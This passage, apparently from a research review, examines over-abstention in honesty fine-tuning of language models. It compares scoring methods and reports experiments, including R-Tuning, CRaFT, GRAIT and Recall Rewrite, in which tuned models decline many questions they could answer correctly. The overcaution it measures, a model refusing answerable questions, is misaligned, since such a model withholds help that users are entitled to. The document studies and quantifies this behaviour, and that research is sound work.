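If the untrained model answers everything and training changes only its willingness to answer, the Truthful Helpfulness Score and the honesty score always rank trained versions of that model in the same order. The Truthful Helpfulness Score then equals the untrained model's correct rate × (2 × honesty score − 1), which for the invented model is 60 × (2 × 0.75 − 1) = 30. The two scores can disagree only if training also changes which questions the model can answer.

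Zhu and colleagues built their main counterexample on such changes. They imagine a model that gets 50 of 100 questions right and 50 wrong, and two trained versions of it:

- Version A gives 30 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and declines 50 questions. It declines 10 that the untrained model got right.
- Version B gives 30 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and declines 55 questions. It declines 15 that the untrained model got right, but correctly answers 5 that the untrained model got wrong.

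Zhu and colleagues call version B better because it gives as many right answers as version A and fewer wrong ones. But version A has the higher honesty score, 80.0 to 79.4, because the score counts B's five additional abstentions and leaves out its five new correct answers. Version A also scores slightly higher, 0.55 to 0.548, on a reliability measure that Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024, even though that measure uses only the totals.

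Zhu and colleagues report that the truthful rate also favours version A, by 80 to 75. They appear to give credit for attempting any question the untrained model knew, even if the new answer is wrong. Under Cheng and colleagues' published definition, the two versions tie at 70, each with 30 correct answers and 40 warranted abstentions. Version B makes fewer errors, but the tied scores still don't reflect this.

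The honesty score and attempted accuracy also fail to measure how many questions a model answers correctly. Of two more invented versions, one declines exactly the 50 questions that the untrained model got wrong and answers the other 50 correctly, while the second answers all 100 correctly. Both versions get perfect scores on both measures.

In these examples, the ranking hardly depends on a value judgement about how bad errors are. Each better model has either fewer wrong answers and at least as many right ones, or more right answers and no more wrong ones, so the order is the same under any penalty above zero for wrong answers. The honesty score's comparison of versions A and B can still be defended as a narrower measurement, since version B did withhold more of the answers that the untrained model used to give, but it fails as a measure of which model serves users better.

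Choosing between two models takes a value judgement when one makes fewer errors and the other gives more correct answers, as with CRaFT and the basic recipe. CRaFT avoids a further 12.0 points of errors but loses a further 10.6 points of correct answers, so it is better only if avoiding an error is worth more than about 0.88 correct answers. The invented examples do not help with that choice, and the weight of 2.02 decides it in CRaFT's favour without an argument for how much errors should count.

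### Two-pass evaluation and the Refusal Index

Unlike these scores, the two-pass evaluation by Pan and colleagues separates over-abstentions from warranted ones by making the trained model answer the questions it first declined. Researchers can then count correct answers, wrong answers, abstentions where the model would have been right, and abstentions where it would have been wrong.

The result depends on whether the model obeys the instruction to answer. If a model declines again, Pan and colleagues grade the response as wrong, so an abstention that may have been unnecessary counts as warranted. They report that most models rarely declined again. The wording of the instruction still deserves some care. Epoch AI compared nine instructions on 12 models before choosing one.

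Pan and colleagues estimate a *Refusal Index* from the four counts. They assume that the model has some probability of declining each question and some probability of getting it wrong. The index is the rank correlation between these two probabilities. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if its abstentions are unrelated to its errors.

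One run cannot reveal these probabilities, only whether the model declined and whether its answer was wrong. The researchers therefore infer the correlation in three steps:

1. They assume that every question has two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to decline it and one for its difficulty, and that the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ.
2. They set one cut-off on each score to match the observed share of declined questions and the share of wrong answers when the model has to answer.
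3. They find the ρ that best reproduces the four counts, and convert it to a rank correlation with the formula (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

For the invented model, with 12 over-abstentions among 40 abstentions, ρ comes to about 0.71 and the index to about 0.69.

The index is meant to stay the same when only a model's caution changes. Pan and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with four prompts that encouraged abstention to different degrees. Across five models, the index varied by an average of 9% around its mean, compared with 22% for the F-score and 31% for overall accuracy. Gemma 3 12B was an exception, at 23%. The index also correlated at 0.85 with AUROC, which takes more computation. To calculate AUROC, the researchers asked each question 100 times and used the share of attempts as a confidence score.

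Across 16 models, accuracy on SimpleQA explained only about a quarter of the differences in the index, and model size was not strongly related to it. The developer mattered more. Claude models had the highest values, and most Qwen models also did better than their accuracy would predict, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models did worse. This suggests that training methods affect how well a model chooses what to decline, although the study did not vary the training.

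The index also has weaknesses. Its rankings of models agreed only moderately across eight test settings, scoring 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.90 for the F-score. But much of the F-score's consistency came from accuracy and refusal rates. After the researchers removed the effects of both, the index scored 0.49 and the F-score 0.39. Pan and colleagues also warn that the index needs large question sets because the signal is weak.

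More importantly for over-abstention, the index measures the quality of the ordering, not how often a model declines. A model that declines 90% of questions can have the same index as one that declines 10%, and will withhold far more correct answers. Studies therefore need to report coverage and forced accuracy alongside the index.

### Reporting the whole curve

A single score assumes one penalty for errors and measures a model at one level of caution. The underlying numbers let readers compare models using a penalty that fits their own use. In the MMLU results for Llama 3 8B, the untrained model is the best of the three if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.25 times the credit for a correct one. The basic recipe is best between 0.25 and 0.88, and CRaFT is best above 0.88. A user who wants a quick list of ideas and one who is checking a drug dose can each use these thresholds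 to pick the right version, but neither could do so from the scores of 0, 20 and 34 alone.

The model trained with CRaFT attempted about 63% of the questions, and the one trained with the basic recipe attempted about 86%. These results therefore don't show whether CRaFT made the model better at separating questions it can answer correctly from those it can't, or only made it more cautious. To find out, researchers would have to limit the basic-recipe model to 63% of the questions as well and see how many correct answers it kept. An error-coverage curve for each model makes that comparison at every level of caution.

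If a model abstains by saying "I don't know" and gives no confidence score, there is no threshold to adjust. Researchers can still trace a curve by varying how strongly the prompt encourages abstention, as Pan and colleagues did. This gives a few points on the curve, but a cautious prompt may change the answers as well as the number of abstentions. Researchers can also ask each question many times, use the share of responses that attempt an answer as the confidence score, and apply a series of thresholds to it. A hundred samples per question takes a lot of compute for a large model.

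When a full curve is impractical, a study can report the shares of right, wrong and declined responses, along with the model's accuracy when it is forced to answer every question. Those four numbers are enough to calculate the F-score, the Omniscience Index and the number of over-abstentions, provided that forcing the model to answer doesn't change the answers it would have given anyway. A full curve should also mark the model's default setting, because most users will never change it.

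## Fine-tuning experiments on how many correct answers are lost

Two early studies of over-abstention measured how many correct answers models lost after honesty fine-tuning, and later researchers still use their methods as baselines. Cheng et al. and Yang et al. both trained chat versions of Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023, on trivia questions from TriviaQA. Llama 2 is much weaker than current models.

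The tuned model in the first study declined about 43% of the questions it knew, while the tuned models in the second declined 10% to 16% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Part of the gap comes from the studies' different definitions of knowing an answer.

### A strict standard for what a model knows

Cheng and colleagues trained their models on 78,899 questions and tested them on another 11,313. At their labelling threshold of 1.0, a question counted as known only if the untuned model answered it correctly in all ten samples. All other questions had the same fixed refusal as their training target. The table gives the outcomes after supervised fine-tuning, as shares of all test questions.

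| Model and source of labels | Correct | Warranted abstention | Abstention on a known question | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, its own labels | 28.57% | 46.19% | 19.24% | 6.00% |
| Llama 2 7B, labels made for Mistral 7B | 18.35% | 50.65% | 27.68% | 3.31% |
| Llama 2 7B, labels made for Baichuan2 7B | 8.85% | 53.07% | 36.37% | 1.71% |
| Llama 2 13B, its own labels | 33.92% | 41.43% | 17.45% | 7.20% |
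| Llama 2 70B, its own labels | 57.78% | 22.68% | 10.78% | 8.66% |

For the 7B model, 45.05% of the test questions counted as known. After training on its own labels, the model declined to answer about 43% of these known questions (19.24% of the whole test set). It attempted 34.57% of all questions and answered about 83% of those correctly.

The 45.05% is the share of questions that the model got right ten times out of ten before training. Its ordinary accuracy must have been higher, because it would also have answered many of the less certain questions correctly. Yang and colleagues measured the same untuned model's accuracy at 69.07% on a slightly smaller set of TriviaQA questions. Using 45.05% as the starting accuracy would put the loss at about 16 points, which is too low.

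If that figure roughly holds for the larger test set, fine-tuning removed about 40 points of correct answers. At most 6 of those points became wrong answers, since the tuned model's wrong answers totaled no more than 6 points. The remaining 34 points or so, about half of what the untuned model could answer, must be over-abstentions in the strict sense. This estimate is rough because the two studies graded answers differently.

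The official count of 19.24% is lower because it treats a refusal as warranted even when the model gets the question right nine times in ten. The results show that some questions labelled "unknown" are answerable. The tuned model answered 28.57% of all questions correctly, but the known questions it attempted made up only 25.81%. The unknown questions it attempted made up another 8.8%, so it must have answered at least 2.8 of those 8.8 points correctly.

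In *Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) repeated the supervised training on Llama 2 7B and got nearly the same result on TriviaQA, with 28.0% correct answers and 45.2% warranted abstentions. Mistral 7B, another model from 2023, answered 50.8% of the questions correctly with only a prompt allowing it to say "I don't know", and 31.4% after they fine-tuned it.

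Their results on Natural Questions, which neither study used for training, were less consistent. Mistral's correct answers fell from 23.6% with the prompt to 4.8% after fine-tuning. Llama 2 7B answered 32.8% correctly after fine-tuning, about twice the 15.93% that Cheng and colleagues found for the same model and method. The two teams used different learning rates and numbers of training passes, so the loss on unfamiliar questions may depend heavily on such settings.

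### The labelling threshold

Lowering the labelling threshold changes some refusals in the training data to answers. Cheng and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that lower ones led to more correct answers but fewer warranted abstentions. The truthful rate, which is the sum of the two, was highest at 1.0. The researchers describe higher thresholds as more truthful and lower ones as more helpful.

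Li and colleagues report figures for a similar threshold. Their contrastive learning method makes the model's internal representation of a question and its reference answer more similar to that of a good response and less similar to that of a bad one. The good response is "I don't know" for questions below the threshold and a correct answer for questions above it, even if the model sometimes gets those questions wrong.

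| Threshold for Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: warranted abstention | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: warranted abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.7% | 34.5% | 29.8% | 32.4% |
| 0.7 | 37.3% | 40.9% | 21.8% | 45.4% |
| 0.9 | 15.7% | 57.9% | 13.5% | 50.3% |

On TriviaQA, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 reduced correct answers by 5.4 points and increased warranted abstentions by 6.4 points. Raising it to 0.9 reduced correct answers by another 21.6 points and increased warranted abstentions by only 17.0. The truthful rate therefore peaked at 0.7, as it did on the other dataset. In the earlier study, it kept rising up to a threshold of 1.0. A stricter threshold thus reliably lowers the number of correct answers and does not always improve the score, even when the score gives generous credit for abstention.

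Raising the threshold changes both which questions get a refusal and how many refusals the training data contain. To test the second effect, An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, trained on 20,000 examples each time and changed only the proportion with real answers. As that proportion rose, the tuned model gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. The effect was strongest on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of school science questions, both of which the untuned models mostly answered correctly. Including too many refusals can therefore cause over-abstention on its own. The researchers infer that this kind of fine-tuning cannot eliminate over-abstention and hallucination at the same time.

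### Labels made for another model

To see whether a developer could reuse existing labels, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on labels made for two other models. With Baichuan2's labels, its correct answers fell from 28.57% to 8.85%, and it declined about 81% of the questions it knew. With Mistral's labels, it declined about 61% of those questions.

Both borrowed sets contained many more refusals than Llama's own, which may explain part of the extra caution, but the mismatch probably did harm too. The model trained on Baichuan2's labels attempted only 10.6% of the questions, less than a third as many as the model trained on its own labels. If it had attempted only the questions it was surest of, its accuracy on attempted questions should have risen well above 83%, but it was 84%.

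### Model size

Larger models lost a smaller share of their correct answers. The 7B model declined one question it could have answered correctly for every 1.5 correct answers it gave, and the 70B model declined one for every 5.4. The 70B model was also the most accurate on the questions it attempted, at about 87%, but it gave more wrong answers in total because it attempted almost twice as many questions.

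Part of the improvement may come from how the researchers chose the final model. For the 7B model, they saved a copy after each of ten passes through the data and kept the one that did best on a validation set. At 70B, the copy with the lowest validation loss tended to decline many known questions, so they used the last copy instead. They made this choice to avoid over-abstention, and the usual procedure would have given a worse figure than 10.78%.

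Yang and colleagues found a smaller improvement with size in their own experiments. After tuning with one of their labelling methods, the 7B model declined 11.4% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, the 13B model 10.7% and the 70B model 6.5%.

### What preference optimisation recovers

Supervised fine-tuning never shows the model an example in which "I don't know" is a mistake, whereas preference optimisation does.

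Cheng and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on half of their data, then collected its responses to the other half and arranged them in pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They used the pairs in three ways:

- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on the pairs themselves.
- Best-of-ten sampling trains a separate reward model on the pairs, generates ten responses to each question and returns the one with the highest score.
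- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method, trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

| Llama 2 7B | TriviaQA: correct | TriviaQA: warranted abstention | TriviaQA: truthful rate | Natural Questions: correct | Natural Questions: warranted abstention | Natural Questions: truthful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 37.36% | 29.58% | 66.93% | 19.75% | 41.72% | 61.47% |
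| Supervised fine-tuning | 28.57% | 46.19% | 74.75% | 15.93% | 53.99% | 69.92% |
| DPO | 39.30% | 38.59% | 77.89% | 20.91% | 45.60% | 66.51% |
| Best of ten | 38.37% | 40.59% | 78.96% | 20.55% | 47.40% | 67.95% |
| PPO | 35.90% | 40.57% | 76.47% | 23.13% | 42.08% | 65.21% |

On TriviaQA, DPO gave 10.7 points more correct answers than supervised fine-tuning and 7.6 points fewer warranted abstentions. It gave more of both than the prompt did, so it did more than restore the model's willingness to answer. Best-of-ten sampling had a slightly higher truthful rate, but it needs ten responses and a reward model for every question.

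DPO's truthful rate was 11.0 points above the prompt's on TriviaQA but only 5.0 points above it on Natural Questions, where it was 3.4 points below supervised fine-tuning's. This is mainly because DPO makes the model answer more often, and the model can answer fewer of the questions in Natural Questions. About 75% of them count as unknown, compared with 55% in TriviaQA. Relative to supervised fine-tuning, DPO lost a similar number of warranted abstentions on both sets (7.6 points on TriviaQA and 8.4 on Natural Questions), but it gained only 5.0 points of correct answers on Natural Questions.

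Whether this is a failure depends on how much harm wrong answers do. The DPO model still gave almost a third more correct answers on Natural Questions than the supervised model. Yet it declined about the same share of questions about invented entities, 98.08% compared with 98.01% for the supervised model. The PPO model declined only 92.66%.

At a threshold of 1.0, the model trained with DPO alone sometimes failed to reproduce the fixed refusal accurately. The researchers identified refusals by their wording, and the model's measured truthful rate was only 66.14%. Adding a little supervised training on the preferred responses raised the rate to 77.89%, but part of this improvement may reflect more accurate refusal wording rather than better judgement.

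Later methods of a similar kind have had mixed results. The contrastive method of Li and colleagues also treats "I don't know" as a bad response to a known question. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, it raised Llama 2 7B's correct answers on TriviaQA from 28.0% to 37.3% but lowered Mistral 7B's from 31.4% to 24.4%. On Natural Questions, it lowered Llama's correct answers from 32.8% to 21.8% and raised Mistral's from 4.8% to 9.3%.

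*Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies preference optimisation to models that handle images, again to reduce the over-refusal that supervised training often causes. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) compares training methods on three such models, using questions that cannot be answered from the image. In one test condition, models trained with supervised fine-tuning or a preference method called ORPO refused 84% to 95% of these questions. With DPO, one model refused 89%, but the other two refused only 31% and 40%. The researchers found no false refusals on a set of ordinary control questions, so DPO's weaker effect on two of the models had no visible benefit here.

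### Four ways to label the same questions

Yang and colleagues started from the opposite end of the threshold range. They selected 8,000 TriviaQA questions from a pool in which the untuned model got half right and half wrong, so that refusals would not dominate. They treated a question as known if even one of its ten sampled responses was correct. They then compared four ways of turning the ten responses into training data for Llama 2 13B:

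- *Absolute* uses a correct answer as the target for a known question and an apology for an unknown one.
- *Confidence-Num* does the same but starts each correct answer with a percentage, such as "I'm about 90% confident".
- *Confidence-Verb* uses words in place of the percentage, from "I'm really not sure about this" to "I'm absolutely certain".
- *Multisample* keeps all ten responses as separate training examples and replaces each wrong one with an apology. A question that the model got right three times in ten therefore appears with three answers and seven refusals.

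The next table gives the over-conservativeness score on three test sets. This score is the share of questions answered correctly before tuning that the tuned model declined. The second set is an unambiguous subset of Natural Questions, and the third is 1,000 easy questions that the model wrote and could answer. The last column gives the prudence score, or how often the model declined TriviaQA questions it could not answer.

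| Llama 2 13B | Over-conservativeness: TriviaQA | Over-conservativeness: Natural Questions subset | Over-conservativeness: model's own questions | Prudence: TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 12.50% | 5.03% | 1.50% | 33.77% |
| Absolute | 9.94% | 9.80% | 8.00% | 47.70% |
| Confidence-Num | 12.38% | 12.22% | 5.10% | 61.11% |
| Confidence-Verb | 10.68% | 13.62% | 3.60% | 58.91% |
| Multisample | 15.89% | 24.37% | 9.40% | 67.72% |

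Multisample over-abstained most on every set, even though it had the highest honesty score on TriviaQA. Before training, the model got 73.71% of the TriviaQA questions right. After training with Multisample, it declined 15.89% of those, or almost 12% of all TriviaQA questions. One likely reason for the over-abstention is that when the model gets a question right three times in ten, Multisample's training data contains more refusals than answers for that question, while the other three methods always use an answer as the target.

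Confidence-Verb offered a better compromise than Absolute. It declined far more unanswerable TriviaQA questions with nearly the same over-abstention, and accuracy fell only from 73.71% to 73.34%. That small drop understates the loss, because declining 10.68% of the questions the model previously answered correctly should have lowered accuracy by nearly 8 points. The difference must come from questions the model newly got right and from responses that expressed doubt but still contained the answer, which the researchers count as accurate.

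A small addition to the training data could greatly increase over-conservativeness. The tuned models rarely abstained on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, so the researchers added 284 MMLU questions to the original 8,000 training questions. For Multisample, over-conservativeness on MMLU then rose from 4.15% to 44.61%, and accuracy fell from 49.90% to 33.73%. For Confidence-Verb, over-conservativeness rose only from 1.03% to 5.30%.

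Yang and colleagues also raised the labelling threshold for Absolute and, like Cheng and colleagues, found that the model became more prudent and more conservative. The threshold therefore probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. But the studies also used different training schedules, mixes of known and unknown questions, and definitions of a lost answer, so nobody can attribute the gap to the threshold alone.

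### Newer models

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that the problem persists in models newer than Llama 2. An and Xu used R-Tuning to train Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on ParaRel, the set of short factual questions used in the original R-Tuning experiments. They then tested the models on ParaRel and other question sets. The table gives overall accuracy before and after training, counting answers marked "unsure" as abstentions.

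| | ParaRel | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8% → 40.5% | 68.4% → 26.3% | 37.1% → 10.8% | 65.3% → 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.1% → 31.8% | 51.7% → 15.1% | 27.6% → 4.5% | 68.8% → 19.9% |

On the kind of question they were trained on, one model lost about a sixth of its correct answers and the other about a quarter. On the other question sets, they lost between 60% and 84%. These losses include answers that became wrong as well as answers the models withheld. But An and Xu's other scores imply that, on TriviaQA, the tuned Llama model declined roughly half or more of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

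Losses on unfamiliar questions are sometimes smaller. An and colleagues trained models on TriviaQA and then tested them on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Training with the basic recipe reduced wrong answers from 28.8% to 11.8% of all questions and correct answers from 71.2% to 61.0%. The model therefore avoided 59% of its errors and lost 14% of its correct answers.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) tests Trust-Align 3B and 7B, two published models fine-tuned for better abstention, on questions accompanied by retrieved documents. On the answerable questions, the 3B model's overall accuracy was 22.7%, compared with 49.1% before this fine-tuning. The 7B model's was 24.5%, compared with 57.9% before.

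The two models were also poor at choosing which answerable questions to decline. The starting models got 43.2% and 52.4% of the declined questions right, only slightly less than their accuracy on all answerable questions, so each tuned model declined about half of the questions its starting model could answer. Attempted accuracy changed little, rising from 50.3% to 52.2% for the smaller model and falling from 60.5% to 57.4% for the larger. The researchers note that they tested how well the training carries over to a new setting, rather than how well it works on the tasks it was designed for.

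The form of the training targets still matters in the newest of these experiments. *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (2026) covers video models and includes questions whose answer is not visible but can be guessed from clues in the clip. After training on targets that favoured refusal, Qwen3-VL-2B declined 84.6% of the guessable questions and 10.7% of those that the clip fully answered. When the targets allowed for guesses, these rates were 47.1% and 7.1%, and the model still declined more than 92% of the questions that could not be answered from the clip.

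## Experiments on the causes and on repairing the training data

Zhu and colleagues argue that the basic recipe creates two kinds of conflict in the training data, static and dynamic, and that both cause over-abstention. They designed their method, CRaFT, to remove these conflicts.

### Two kinds of conflict

In a static conflict, two nearly identical questions have opposite training targets. Zhu and colleagues give the example of asking which city Chicago O'Hare International Airport is in and which city Chicago Rockford International Airport is in. A model that answers "Chicago" both times is right about O'Hare but wrong about the other airport, which is in Rockford. The recipe therefore keeps "Chicago" as the target for the O'Hare question and sets "I don't know" as the target for the Rockford question, although the model has similar internal representations of the two. After training,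 it may decline to answer both.

To measure static conflict, the researchers compared the model's last-layer activations across questions. They found that many of the "I don't know" questions closely matched a question that kept its answer, with a cosine similarity above a set level such as 0.97. This doesn't establish that such pairs cause over-abstention, because a model could also respond to the conflict by answering both questions.

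Dynamic conflict arises because fine-tuning changes what a model can answer. In the researchers' example, the untuned model wrongly says that only one Scottish league team has a name ending in "United". During training it starts giving the reference answer, three, but the target for that question is still "I don't know".

In a test of rehearsal training, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 MMLU questions that it already answered correctly and confidently, so that the training added little new knowledge. They then retested it on every question. Before training, the model's probability of giving the right option was below 0.5 on 5,175 questions. That probability rose on 3,571 of them (69%).

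That figure overstates how many questions became answerable, because even a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts as an improvement. Only 13% of the questions that started at 0.5 or above improved, so rehearsal may only have made the model's probabilities more even. On TriviaQA, where correctness is the share of ten sampled answers that are right, only about 12% of the questions below 0.5 improved. Using 8,000 rehearsal questions instead of 1,000 raised that percentage to 22.5%.

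### How CRaFT selects training examples

CRaFT keeps the two targets of the basic recipe but is more selective about which questions receive them.

1. Ask the untuned model every question and record its correctness and its certainty. For multiple-choice questions, certainty is high when the model puts most of its probability on one option, right or wrong. For open questions, it is the average similarity in meaning among ten sampled answers.
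2. Run rehearsal training on a copy of the model, ask the copy every question, and record the change in correctness.
3. Split the questions at a correctness threshold. Drop those below it whose correctness did not fall during rehearsal, because the model may be learning to answer them.
4. From the questions above the threshold, keep those with the highest certainty, along with their answers. From the remaining questions below it, keep those with the lowest certainty and set "I don't know" as the target.
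5. Fine-tune the original model on the selected examples.

Step 3 addresses dynamic conflict and step 4 addresses static conflict. Zhu and colleagues chose certainty because it changes smoothly with the model's activations, whereas a tiny change in activations can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Similar questions should therefore have similar certainty and be less likely to end up with opposite targets.

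For both CRaFT and the basic recipe, the researchers report one answer for every four refusals, which means 4,000 refusals in the MMLU training set of 5,000. This is hard to reconcile with a threshold of 0.5, because at most 1,604 of the 5,175 questions below 0.5 would remain after step 3. Either the set had fewer refusals than the ratio implies, or the threshold was higher. If the threshold was higher, at least 60% of the refusals would have been for questions where the model gave the right option a probability of 0.5 or more.

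### Fewer errors, but also fewer correct answers

The table gives the percentages of correct and wrong answers for both Llama models, including versions of CRaFT with only one of its two filters. The researchers trained the models on MMLU for the multiple-choice tests and on TriviaQA for the open-ended ones. ARC-Challenge is a multiple-choice set of school science questions.

| Correct / wrong (%) | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
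|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 2 7B**, untrained | 45.6 / 52.8 | 53.9 / 46.0 | 54.0 / 46.0 | 29.3 / 70.7 |
| Basic recipe | 44.5 / 39.6 | 55.8 / 38.1 | 41.3 / 18.3 | 16.2 / 27.6 |
| Certainty filter only | 39.7 / 31.0 | 51.4 / 32.3 | 45.2 / 20.5 | 21.2 / 38.8 |
| Rehearsal filter only | 38.4 / 32.1 | 52.5 / 32.9 | 38.5 / 15.7 | 14.6 / 22.1 |
| CRaFT | 43.9 / 36.4 | 54.7 / 35.9 | 38.5 / 12.9 | 15.8 / 22.4 |
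| **Llama 3 8B**, untrained | 66.8 / 33.1 | 80.6 / 19.5 | 66.8 / 33.2 | 40.3 / 59.7 |
| Basic recipe | 63.9 / 21.6 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 17.2 / 25.6 |
| Certainty filter only | 57.5 / 15.3 | 75.8 / 14.9 | 49.1 / 18.0 | 22.3 / 41.6 |
| Rehearsal filter only | 62.1 / 18.4 | 78.2 / 17.3 | 43.0 / 11.2 | 15.8 / 23.5 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 / 9.6 | 74.1 / 12.7 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 19.0 / 27.5 |

CRaFT beat the basic recipe on the Truthful Helpfulness Score in all eight comparisons, but it gave fewer correct answers in seven of them. In the eighth, Llama 3 on Natural Questions, it gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues say that CRaFT alleviates over-refusal, but if that means losing fewer correct answers, the results mostly contradict it.

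CRaFT's additional abstentions were still better than random ones. On MMLU with Llama 3, they removed 10.6 points of correct answers and 12.0 points of wrong ones. Abstaining at random on the same number of questions that the basic model answered would have removed about 17 points of correct answers and 6 points of wrong ones.

The partial versions also raise doubts about the proposed causes. If refusals for newly answerable questions led models to over-abstain, dropping those questions should have raised correct answers, but with the rehearsal filter alone, correct answers fell in all eight comparisons. This isn't decisive, because the method replaces the dropped questions with other refusals to keep the ratio, and those may have made the model more cautious. The certainty filter alone raised correct answers on TriviaQA and Natural Questions by about 4 to 5 points, but it also increased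 wrong answers and lowered correct ones on both multiple-choice tests.

### Selection by gradient or by probe

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *GRAIT*, select refusals by their gradients. An example's gradient describes how training on it would change the model's parameters, so two examples with similar gradients have similar effects. Let g(x) be the gradient from training the model to answer "I don't know" to question x, and let u and k be the averages of g over the unknown and known questions. The method first keeps the refusals for which the product g(x)·u is largest, because these do most to make the model decline unknown questions. It then weights each of them in proportion to

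exp[g(x)·(u − k)/τ],

where τ is a constant (0.05 in the experiments). A refusal that would also make the model decline known questions has a smaller weight.

With Llama 2, GRAIT reduced wrong answers on MMLU by 12.5 points compared with the basic recipe, to 27.1%, and correct answers by only 1.0 point, to 43.5%. With Llama 3, wrong answers on MMLU fell to 6.9%, but correct answers fell to 50.4%, even lower than with CRaFT. On Natural Questions, telling Llama 3 that it could say "I don't know" worked better than GRAIT, with 31.1% correct answers against 21.9% and almost the same share of wrong ones.

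The weighting, the part meant to prevent over-abstention, raised correct answers in all eight comparisons, but only by 0.3 to 1.7 points. The researchers found a correlation of 0.886 between how strongly a refusal pushes the model to decline unknown questions and how strongly it does so for known ones. They conclude that over-refusal "can only be alleviated, but not completely eliminated".

In the GRAIT experiments, Zhu and colleagues reran CRaFT with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. The original CRaFT experiments on open questions had updated all of the model's parameters. With LoRA, Llama 3's correct answers on TriviaQA rose from 43.5% to 57.8%, and its wrong answers from 10.9% to 27.7%. The basic recipe's results changed by a similar amount, so the training set-up mattered far more here than the choice between the two methods.

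Correctness labels also contain noise, such as lucky guesses and right answers in the wrong format. An and colleagues address this with GeoDe, which trains a probe to predict from the model's activations whether the model will answer a question correctly. They discard questions in the "gray zone" near the probe's dividing line and fine-tune on the 25% farthest from that line.

The helpfulness score is an F1 measure that combines the share of known questions the tuned model still answers correctly with the share of its answers that are right. On Natural Questions, Llama 3 scored 47.0 with R-Tuning, 51.6 when the probe relabelled the questions without discarding any, and 54.0 with GeoDe. A matching score for abstention stayed at about 78–79. This is better evidence of reduced over-abstention than CRaFT's results, though a higher F1 can also reflect fewer errors. However, Qwen3 8B's helpfulness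 score on SciQ fell from 86.5 to 81.8.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no label with a score for how well the model knows each answer, based on several sampled responses, and gives better-known answers more weight in training. But better labels may not help with every error. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) distinguishes errors that draw on knowledge of a subject from errors made without such knowledge. Models tuned to refuse declined only 33% of test questions that produced the first kind, because the internal states behind these errors varied too much between subjects for the models to learn a common pattern of refusal.

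### Rewriting responses to fit what a model knows

Most chatbot training data consists of long responses that mix known and unknown facts, so a single label per question is too coarse. Becker and colleagues therefore work with individual claims. Their main method, Recall Rewrite, produced the model that declined to describe Lovenox.

A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits each training response into claims and writes five questions about every claim that requires knowledge. The model under study answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a matching answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then rewrites the response without the unknown claims. For Qwen3-4B, this removed 20.6% of the claims that required knowledge and turned 302 of 3,467 responses into refusals.

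The researchers tested the model's refusals on three question sets, each half answerable and half unanswerable. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model refused, and precision is the share of its refusals that were to unanswerable questions. Because the halves are equal, recall and precision together determine the share of answerable questions it refused.

| Ordinary fine-tuning → Recall Rewrite | Recall | Precision | Answerable questions declined |
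|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 56.6% → 64.1% | 83.1% → 74.0% | 12% → 23% |
| Invented concepts | 43.9% → 66.3% | 79.0% → 71.4% | 12% → 27% |
| Real queries with an invented noun | 50.7% → 79.1% | 67.7% → 62.6% | 24% → 47% |

Recall Rewrite had the higher F1 score on all three sets, but it roughly doubled the share of answerable questions that the model declined. The last column gives an upper limit on over-abstention in the strict sense.

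Recall Rewrite looks better when its refusals are compared with the ordinary model's answers. It declined to write 252 of 500 biographies. When the ordinary model wrote about those 252 people, fewer than 40% of its claims were true in 224 of the biographies, and at least 70% were true in only one. On WildHalu, a set of 500 prompts about a wider range of subjects, Recall Rewrite declined 55. The ordinary model had been mostly wrong on 31 of these and mostly right on 8.

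On WildHalu, however, shorter responses accounted for more of the lost information than refusals did. The total number of supported claims fell from 8,059 to 6,157, and the average per response fell from 17.1 to 13.8. About three quarters of the total drop came from shorter responses to prompts that both models answered, so a count of over-abstentions would not include it.

Some of the over-abstention probably began with mistakes in the rewritten data. GPT-5 mini replaced seven responses with refusals even though it had removed no claims from them. One of these was the solution to a logic puzzle about pizza. Another 107 responses were replaced with refusals although the method had removed no more than a quarter of their claims that required knowledge. Many of these responses were computer code. Becker and colleagues suggest never substituting a refusal when every claim is known.

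### What the ratio of answers to refusals explains

CRaFT, GRAIT and the basic recipe all used one answer for every four refusals, so the ratio cannot explain the differences between them. It may explain part of the over-abstention they share, because Llama 3 could answer two thirds of the MMLU questions before training, yet four fifths of its training targets were refusals.

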